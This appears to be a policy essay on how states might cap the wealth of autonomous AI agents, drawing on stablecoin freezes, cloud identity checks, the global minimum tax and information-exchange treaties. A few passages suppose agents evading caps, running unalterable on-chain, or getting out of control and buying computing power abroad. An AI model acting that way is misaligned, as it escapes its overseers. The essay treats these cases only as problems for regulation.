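Circle and Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, can each block an address so that the tokens there cannot move. Tether says it has frozen more than $2 billion of its tokens, largely at the request of law enforcement. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can block a Bitcoin address in this way.

The American GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to run anti-money-laundering programmes and to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when lawfully ordered to. A foreign issuer must be able to obey such orders before American exchanges may offer its token. The act takes effect by January 2027.

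Since June 2024, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has required stablecoin issuers to obtain authorisation and to redeem tokens at face value. Unlike the American act, it does not require every token to have a freezing function, so duties to freeze come mainly from sanctions and criminal law. A related regulation requires crypto companies to collect the names of the sender and recipient of a transfer.

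Neither the American nor the European law limits how much a holder may have. A legislature would have to make it unlawful to exceed a cap before a freeze could be used to enforce one. Even then a freeze would be a clumsy remedy, because Circle can block only a whole address. If the cap is $1 million and an agent holds $1.4 million in one USDC wallet, a freeze would also block the $1 million the agent may lawfully keep. A warning with a deadline would work better, as long as someone reads it.

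American courts have also limited what the government can block. Tornado Cash is software on the Ethereum blockchain that pools people's crypto-assets to hide who paid whom. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, saying that criminals had laundered billions of dollars through it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that the disputed parts of Tornado Cash were not property, because nobody could change them, remove them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

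That reasoning could matter for untethered agents if someone built one that ran entirely on a blockchain and could not be altered. Most agents run on servers that somebody owns and can switch off. The ruling also concerned only the software, not the money that passed through it, so Circle can still freeze an agent's USDC under a valid order. The court acknowledged that Congress could close the gap by changing the statute.

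### Identity checks on cloud customers

An agent that hides its money still needs a computer to run on, so cloud providers could serve as a second point of control. Some American officials have wanted these providers to identify their customers for other reasons, mainly to stop foreign hackers.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models with dangerous capabilities. The department issued no final rule in 2024 or 2025, and the reporting duty rested partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. American providers usually know a customer's email address and payment card, which is less than a bank has to know. China has gone further, requiring network companies since 2017 to collect users' real names.

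Even a finished American rule of this kind would leave large gaps in a cap, because it would cover only foreign customers and owners could still run agents on private hardware. Suppose the three largest providers, with 60% of the market, checked every customer, and a quarter of the activity they host moved elsewhere. The checks would then reach 45% of the total.

An agent's use of computing power is also a poor guide to its wealth. An agent that holds $10 million in shares and rarely trades might need only one server at $200 a month. Its provider would notice nothing unusual, and a rule that exempted small customers would miss the agent. If the agent spent the $10 million on chips to run thousands of copies of itself, the provider would almost certainly notice.

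Cloud checks therefore suit a limit on computing power much better than a cap on money. They would support the ration on rented chips described earlier. Large amounts of advanced computing are also hard to find outside the biggest companies, so the agents of most concern would have fewer other places to get it.

### The cost to lawful businesses

Intermediaries that risk a penalty often refuse whole groups of customers instead of judging each one. Suppose a bank earns $50 a year from each agent account. Each year, one account in a thousand breaks the cap, and the bank pays a $100,000 fine for each breach it misses. If it cannot tell which accounts are risky, it expects to pay $100 a year in fines per account, so it does best to close them all. The 999 owners in every thousand who obeyed the law lose their accounts too.

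US officials similarly pressured banks over payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses under Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013. The department ended the programme in 2017 after acknowledging, by Broughel's account, the harm to legitimate firms. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, later sent letters urging banks to hold off on serving crypto companies. Broughel found that officials lacked open legal authority in these cases, but the bank in the example would close the accounts even if officials had it.

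A safe harbour would reduce the damage. If the law fined the bank only when it had skipped a required check of the registry, the bank could keep its lawful customers without risking a fine for each one. The state would then depend on the registry being accurate.

Some lawful businesses keep their accounts but pay more for them. A low-risk shop pays less than 2% of its sales in card fees, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more, according to McCoy and colleagues. If payment companies treated every AI-run company as high-risk, one with $500,000 in annual sales might pay $50,000 in fees instead of $10,000. The higher fees would slow its growth much as a levy does, but the payment company would keep the money and no legislature would have set the rate.

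### Power for the states that host the networks

Control through intermediaries also gives some states power over others. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) describes how global networks tend to grow around a few central companies. A state with legal authority over those companies can use them to watch what others do (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. American officials used its records to track terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 the EU made it disconnect Iranian banks.

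Agents' payments are similarly centred on the United States. Circle, Coinbase, Visa, Mastercard and the three largest cloud providers are all American. Even a state that sets out to host AI-run companies may depend on them. iProUP reports that Circle's stablecoin, USDC, accounts for 46% of stablecoin volume in Argentina. If the United States adopted a cap and ordered Circle to enforce it, an automated company in Buenos Aires might have to comply even if Argentine law set no limit.

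American control over payments would weaken if the United States used it often. Russia and China have both built their own payment-messaging systems, partly to reduce their exposure to Western sanctions. Those systems had to persuade banks to join, and banks change slowly. AI agents could adopt a new token as soon as enough sellers accepted it, so American control over their payments may weaken faster than American control over banks has.

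A smaller state has much less leverage, because a foreign payment company may leave a small market rather than comply. Such a state also cannot easily make Circle freeze the wallet of an agent abroad that has broken no American law. Its cap, if enforced through payment companies, would work well only with American help.

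## Do international agreements hold when a large state stays out?

States that cannot enforce a limit on agents' holdings by themselves could agree to enforce one together. Each could then gain by leaving, and the United States, where most of the payment and cloud companies are based, would be the hardest member to do without. No such agreement exists, so the closest test is the global minimum tax. In 2021 nearly 140 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they earn them. The United States rejected the agreement in January 2025 and obtained an exemption for its companies a year later.

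### Why a state may prefer to stay outside

Suppose ten states each host AI-run companies that make $10 billion of profit a year, and all ten agree to tax it at 15%. Each state collects $1.5 billion. One state then leaves, cuts its rate to 5% and attracts 80% of the profit from the other nine. It collects 5% of $82 billion, or $4.1 billion, while each of the others collects $0.3 billion. The others would collect more if they cut their rates too. Once they all tax at 5%, the profit spreads out again and each state collects $0.5 billion, a third of what it collected under the agreement.

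In *International Tax Competition and Coordination with a Global Minimum Tax*, Devereux (2022) compares rivalry between large states to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although all would gain by cooperating. He calls an agreement on a minimum tax rate "inherently potentially unstable" for this reason. Competition puts much less pressure on sales taxes, because a business cannot easily move its customers. Source levies on AI are attractive for the same reason.

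The members can remove the temptation by collecting the tax that the outsider does not. Suppose the nine remaining states charge an extra 10% on any profit that their companies report in the state that left. The companies then pay 15% wherever they report the profit, so they have no reason to move it. The outsider taxes only its original $10 billion of profit and collects $0.5 billion, when it could have collected $1.5 billion by keeping its rate at 15%.

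For a minimum corporate tax to work without every country, its members have to tax profit wherever a company reports it. Devereux points out that 140 countries could adopt the same rate and still do little about profit shifting if companies moved their profit to a country outside the group. He also argues that the agreement did not need so many members. Most multinationals have their headquarters in a few large countries. Once those countries charge the difference between the minimum rate and the tax a company paid abroad, other countries gain by raising their own taxes. The G7 alone would probably have been enough. By the same logic, the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel hope for would not need every country's consent.

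### The order of the charges

The minimum tax applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose such a group has a subsidiary that makes $100 million of profit in a state that taxes it at 5%. The group has paid $5 million instead of $15 million, so it owes a top-up tax of $10 million before allowances. Three kinds of state can collect it, in this order:

1. The low-tax state can collect the $10 million itself, through a domestic top-up.
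2. If it does not, the state where the group's parent company is based can collect the money.
3. If the parent's state does not act either, other states where the group operates can divide the $10 million between them. This charge is the backstop. Each state's share depends on how many of the group's employees and how much of its equipment are there, so a state with 60% of both (counting only the states that apply the charge) would get $6 million.

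The group pays the same amount in each case, and the order decides only which state receives it. This gives havens a strong reason to take part, because if a haven doesn't collect the money, another state will. Devereux calls the domestic top-up a major concession to low-tax countries, and notes that it appeared in rules published after the countries had signed the agreement. By January 2026, 46 jurisdictions had adopted a domestic top-up, including most of those with low taxes or none, according to Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026).

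Tax havens can still compete for smaller companies under a global minimum tax that covers only large ones. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) models such a tax and finds that, with a minimum rate of about 15%, havens charge large multinationals that rate and small ones less. The havens collect less revenue than before, but other countries gain more than the havens lose. The havens still join because staying out would be even worse for them.

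States would need to change three features of this design before they could use it for AI agents. One is the €750 million revenue threshold. An AI-run company with $5 million of revenue would fall far below it unless the company belonged to a large group, so an agreement with the same threshold would miss most of the companies discussed here.

Another is the allowance for buildings, equipment and staff. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pillar 2 Global Minimum Tax* explains that groups can deduct 8% of the book value of their tangible assets and 10% of their payroll from the profit subject to the top-up, with both rates falling to 5% over ten years. If the subsidiary in the example is an AI-run company with no staff and $400 million of its own chips, it deducts $32 million at the starting rate and owes $6.8 million. If it rents its computing power, it deducts nothing and owes the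 full $10 million. The allowance therefore protects investment in equipment that a limit on agents might be meant to discourage.

The backstop also reaches a company only if it has employees or equipment in the states that apply it. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, note that multinationals may reduce their presence in those states to avoid the backstop, and Cui (2024), in *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, calls the backstop's enforcement power illusory. An AI-run company might have no employees or equipment outside its home state. Other states could then reach it only by basing their shares of the tax on its sales, its payments or the computing power it rents from them.

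### What the tax has done so far

The tax began in 2024, and the first evidence on companies' behaviour comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the body of mostly rich countries that organised the agreement. Its study *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax took effect. The two sets of groups should be similar, so a gap that opens between them in 2024 is probably due to the tax.

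The effective tax rate of the groups above the threshold rose by about 1.7 percentage points. The OECD (2026) found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. Thomas, reporting for Reuters, puts the extra revenue in the first year at €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of corporate tax revenue worldwide. The OECD had predicted that the tax would eventually raise more, $155 billion to $192 billion a year.

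Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, regards this as a poor return on a costly system. Michel works for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours low taxes. He argues that one year is too short to detect a fall in investment, and that other estimates of how companies respond to taxes imply an eventual fall of about 8%. He is right that the first-year result cannot rule out such a fall. A comparison around the threshold is also weak evidence about the largest multinationals, which may respond differently.

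Baumgart, Blaufus and Paczkowski (2026), in *Expected burdens of the global minimum tax*, found that only 22.5% of the firms they studied reported any liability for the tax, and that a few firms accounted for much of the total. This could mean that the tax misses its targets, or that most firms already paid at least the 15% minimum. Reported liabilities were higher in countries with stricter tax enforcement, although the rules are the same everywhere.

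The OECD's forecast for profit shifting is more encouraging. Its model, which accounts for the American exemption, predicts that the tax will reduce shifting by 22.6% to 44.6% compared with having no such tax. Gidron and colleagues estimate that $1,038 billion was shifted in 2023. A reduction in the predicted range would leave $575 billion to $803 billion of that still being shifted.

States have changed their behaviour too. Koch and colleagues examined 223 tax systems and found that the long decline in corporate tax rates appears to have slowed after the 2021 agreement. Low-tax states have partly switched to competing with tax incentives that the new rules favour. Only a limited group of states had adopted all the main charges by 2026, and China and India had taken no substantive steps towards the tax. The agreement seems to have restrained tax competition without stopping it, even with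 several of the world's largest economies outside it.

### How the United States obtained its exemption

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order declaring that the agreement had "no force or effect in the United States". American officials objected mainly to the backstop, which they considered an extraterritorial tax. If an American group paid too little tax in Bermuda, for example, France could charge the group's French subsidiary for part of the difference.

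Congress then drafted section 899, which would have heavily taxed income flowing from the United States to countries that applied the backstop to American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exclude American groups from key parts of the minimum tax. In return, Congress was to drop section 899, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Minimum Tax in Limbo Following Bessent, G7 Agreement*.

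On 5 January 2026 the 147 countries and territories now in the agreement adopted the exemption. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that a group whose ultimate parent is American can choose to have its top-up set at zero worldwide, under both the parent state's charge and the backstop, for financial years starting in 2026 or later. The group must still pay any domestic top-up. Hoekstra (2026), answering for the European Commission, confirmed that this includes the domestic top-ups of EU member states.

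The exemption applies only if the group's home state has a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of at least 15% on much of its large companies' domestic profits, and a broad tax on their foreign income. As of January 2026, only the United States qualified. Mayer Brown infers that the country could lose the exemption if Congress abolished the minimum tax or substantially cut the main corporate rate.

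The American tax on foreign profits is weaker than the global one, mainly because it is based on a company's average rate across all foreign countries. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5% and another $100 million in Germany, where it pays 30%. Its average rate is 17.5%, above the American minimum of 14%, so it owes no more at home. Under the global rules, which treat each country separately, the tax on the haven's profit would still be $10 million short of the 15% minimum.

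### What the exemption does to the design

The American group in that example still pays the $10 million if the haven has a domestic top-up tax; otherwise nobody collects it. Whether American groups pay the minimum tax now depends largely on whether havens charge a top-up, and the exemption gives havens less reason to keep doing so.

Suppose a haven collects $100 million a year in domestic top-ups, $60 million from American groups and $40 million from others. Under the original design, abolishing the charge would have saved these companies nothing, because other states would have collected the money. Now the American groups could save up to $60 million, depending on what they owe at home. The haven would gain if abolishing the charge attracted enough American business to bring in more than the $100 million it gave up. A haven with mostly European clients has less to gain, since their home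 states would still charge them.

The January agreement partly guards against this problem. Mayer Brown reports that a domestic top-up tax loses its recognised status if it spares the groups that benefit from the exemption. A haven therefore cannot easily favour American companies and keep its first claim on everyone else's top-up tax, though it can still abolish the tax for all companies.

Bruegel judges that the minimum tax could have unravelled without the deal, and that the new version preserves it in an "explicitly asymmetric form". Michel argues that the exemption for American groups hardly weakens the tax. He notes that the OECD estimated a larger effect on tax rates when it excluded those groups, which may mean that they already paid more because of the US minimum tax. But the estimate is for 2024, before the exemption existed, so it cannot show how American groups or tax havens will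 respond to the exemption.

European politicians are more worried about the deal. A draft report from a European Parliament committee concluded that it puts EU companies at a disadvantage, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Minimum Tax Rules Hobble Europeans, EU Parliament Report Warns* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *UK, EU Must Grapple With Implications of OECD Side-by-Side Deal* explains that Britain loses the right to tax low-taxed subsidiaries that American groups hold through British companies. The cost is hard to estimate. Tax Justice Network's *EU losing 5 times Greenland’s GDP to Trump’s tax conquest* puts the EU's losses at €14 billion a year, but this figure covers all tax avoidance by American multinationals, much of which began long before the exemption.

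The exemption may also spread. Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) notes that other countries can apply for it and that the members will reassess the arrangement by 2029. Brazil has already asked for a similar exemption, according to a report that Koch and colleagues cite. Mayer Brown suggests that some foreign groups might move their ultimate parent company to the United States. That is a major decision for an established multinational, but an AI-run company could do it by filing papers. An agreement on agents that exempted companies by home state would therefore give almost all AI-run companies a reason to acquire a parent in an exempt state.

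The same package relaxed the rules on tax incentives. States may now offer certain credits for spending or production without triggering a top-up tax. The credits are capped at 5.5% of a company's payroll or depreciation in the state, or alternatively 1% of its tangible assets. A data centre company with $1 billion of chips that lose 30% of their value a year would have $300 million of depreciation, so a state could give it $16.5 million a year in credits. States can still use tax breaks to compete for computing hardware.

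The minimum tax seems to have held up well against small havens but badly against the United States. According to Bruegel, EU countries had large enough markets to apply the backstop to American groups but feared retaliation. The United States also had its own minimum tax, which made the exemption easier to accept. A large state with no limit of its own on agents could do more damage by staying out of an agreement than the United States has done to this one.

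### Exchanging information about bank accounts

Enforcing a limit on holdings also requires information about them, and states have managed to share some of it. Since 2017 or 2018, banks in more than a hundred countries have reported foreign customers' accounts each year, and tax authorities have sent the reports to the customers' home countries. The German tax authority, for example, is supposed to receive information about German clients of Swiss banks without having to ask. Zucman recalls that many people thought this utopian only 10 or 15 years earlier, because they assumed that nobody could make tax havens give up bank secrecy.

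Partial agreements had worked poorly. In 2009 the large economies began pressing tax havens to sign bilateral treaties under which tax authorities could request information. Johannesen and Zucman found in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014) that the treaties mostly led depositors to move money to havens without a treaty rather than bring it home.

The automatic system closed many of those routes. *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimated that it reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by about 11.5%. The paper also found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States, which has not joined. American law requires foreign banks to report on American customers, but the United States sends much less information back. A large outsider can therefore attract money that an agreement drives out of small havens, and here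 too the members have not made the outsider stop.

Deposits are an imperfect measure of success. An owner who leaves $1 million in Switzerland but starts declaring it has complied, although the deposit has not moved. If another owner withdraws the money and buys a flat in Dubai, the fall in deposits looks like success. Zucman cites evidence that some people switched to property, which the exchange does not cover.

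He identifies other weaknesses. Many developing countries do not take part. The system relies on honest reports from banks that used to help clients hide money, and a tax authority in one country cannot audit a bank in another. Many authorities do not appear to use the reports systematically, perhaps because few countries have a wealth tax, which would require them to know what their residents own. Officials enforcing a cap on agents would need this information and would need it to be accurate.

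### Exchanging information about crypto-assets

The bank reporting system largely missed cryptocurrencies, so the OECD created a separate Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. Exchanges, brokers and similar firms must find out where their customers are resident for tax and report those customers' transactions each year. The first countries to adopt it, including the EU's members, required firms to begin collecting data in January 2026 and planned to exchange it in 2027. Others planned to start exchanging data in 2028, and the United States indicated 2029.

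Its main gap as a way to limit agents is that it covers transactions but not balances. An agent that bought $5 million of bitcoin in 2024 and left it untouched would not appear in a report for 2026. Some regulated stablecoins instead fall under an updated version of the bank rules, which does cover balances.

The framework also relies on reports from firms that handle other people's crypto-assets. If an agent moves tokens from an exchange to a wallet it controls, the exchange reports the transfer, but nobody reports what happens afterwards. Nobody files reports for trading software that no person or company controls.

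AI-run companies expose another weakness. When a company holds mostly investments, the reporting firm must identify the people who control it. A company that earns its money from ordinary business is generally exempt, so the report names only the company. If one person owned five AI-run companies that sold translation services, the tax authority could receive five reports without learning that they had the same owner. When the rules require a person's name and no owner can be found, the firm must generally name a senior manager instead, but an AI-run company may not have one.

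### Dean Ball's suggestion of a ban

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and advised the White House on it in 2025, responded to the Argentine plan by suggesting that wholly autonomous companies may need an international ban. A ban has a large practical advantage over a cap, because officials would need to know only whether a company had a responsible human and would not have to add anything up.

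That test could still be easy to pass. The DAO in the Argentine bill has a human promoter, so it might not count as wholly autonomous. If one human signature were enough, owners could hire someone to sign. A stricter ban could require a person who can stop the agent and is liable for what it does, but someone would have to check that this person supervised it.

A ban would also allow most accumulation. For example, an agent could gather $100 million for an attentive human owner. The ban would mainly prevent companies like Bayern's memberless LLC, which a cap on each owner's total cannot cover because they have no owners.

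States outside the ban could still sell charters, as tax havens sell low tax rates. Members could respond by refusing to recognise companies chartered there, so that members' courts would not enforce the companies' contracts and their banks would not open accounts for them. The Argentine company would still legally exist but would struggle to do business in member states. Unlike a top-up tax, refusing recognition would bring members no money, and each would be tempted to make an exception for profitable customers.

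### The AI diplomacy of 2026

Governments began to negotiate about advanced AI in 2026, though not about limits on what AI agents accumulate. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries planned another exchange by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

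Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

Neither arrangement, as reported, mentions a limit on what agents may hold. The incident channel could help if an agent with a great deal of money got out of control in one country and started buying computing power in the other, but only after this had happened. An auditor under the accord might check whether a company enforces its own limits on agents, if it has any. The signatories do not include Circle, Coinbase, Visa or Mastercard, which handle agents' payments, or Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud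 businesses.

### What an agreement on agents would need

Members would first have to agree on what counts as a holding. If the cap is $1 million, an agent with $400,000 in cash and $700,000 of chips breaks it in a state that counts chips but complies in one that does not. Members would also have to decide whether to subtract debts and how to value software that nobody has tried to sell. The minimum tax avoids some of this difficulty by starting from accounts that large corporate groups already prepare, but small AI-run companies may have no comparable accounts.

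States would then need a registry that links agents to owners across borders, because a single state, like a single wallet provider, sees only part of what an owner's agents hold. They would also need to exchange bank and crypto reports, which are the best available check for accounts that owners leave out of the registry.

The agreement would also need a charge on holdings in states that do not join. It could follow the order in which the minimum tax lets states collect. Suppose members agree on a levy of at least 2% a year, and a state outside the agreement charges 0.5%. An AI-run company there with $10 million in holdings would pay $50,000, which is $150,000 less than the agreed minimum. That state could collect the difference by raising its rate. If it did not, the state where the company's human owner lives could collect it. If that state did not either, the states where the company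 sells, banks or rents computing power could divide it between them.

A cap is harder to fit into this scheme, because there is no missing tax to collect. Members could instead charge companies each year for holding more than the cap allows. At 20% a year on anything above $1 million, a company with $5 million would owe $800,000. Members would then earn money by enforcing the cap, whereas ordering accounts frozen would cost them money. But a charge at that rate would only slow a fast-growing company, not stop it.

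All of this depends on having enough members to control the main banks, stablecoin issuers and cloud providers. Parts of this machinery exist for other purposes:

| Element | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition of holdings | Shared accounting rules for large groups' profits | Any agreed definition for agents |
| Registry of agents and owners | National company registers, and proposals such as the A-corp | An international registry |
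| Information exchange | Bank reports since 2017 and 2018, with crypto reports planned from 2027 | Full American participation, and data on chips, software and self-held tokens |
| Charge on non-members | Top-up taxes on large groups' profits | Any charge on agents' holdings, and a backstop that works against the United States |
| Enough members | 147 countries and territories in the tax agreement | Any members for a limit on agents |

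The last requirement makes the United States more important here than it is to the minimum tax. Devereux could suggest the G7 as a sufficient core because its members are home to so many multinationals. The equivalent core for agents' payments is smaller and mostly American. If the United States joined, it could order the companies concerned to enforce a limit almost everywhere. If it stayed out, the other members would have to order American companies to enforce the limit, and the US government might protect those companies, as it protected its multinationals from the backstop.

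A group without the United States would still have some leverage. A stablecoin issuer needs the EU's authorisation to offer its token there, and any state can impose a levy on agents that sell to its citizens. Such a group could begin with a levy on sales, which requires no registry or count of holdings, and invite other states to collect the levy themselves. It could add a cap later if the United States or enough payment companies agreed to cooperate. It would have to expect an American threat like section 899 and decide in advance how much trade it was willing to risk.
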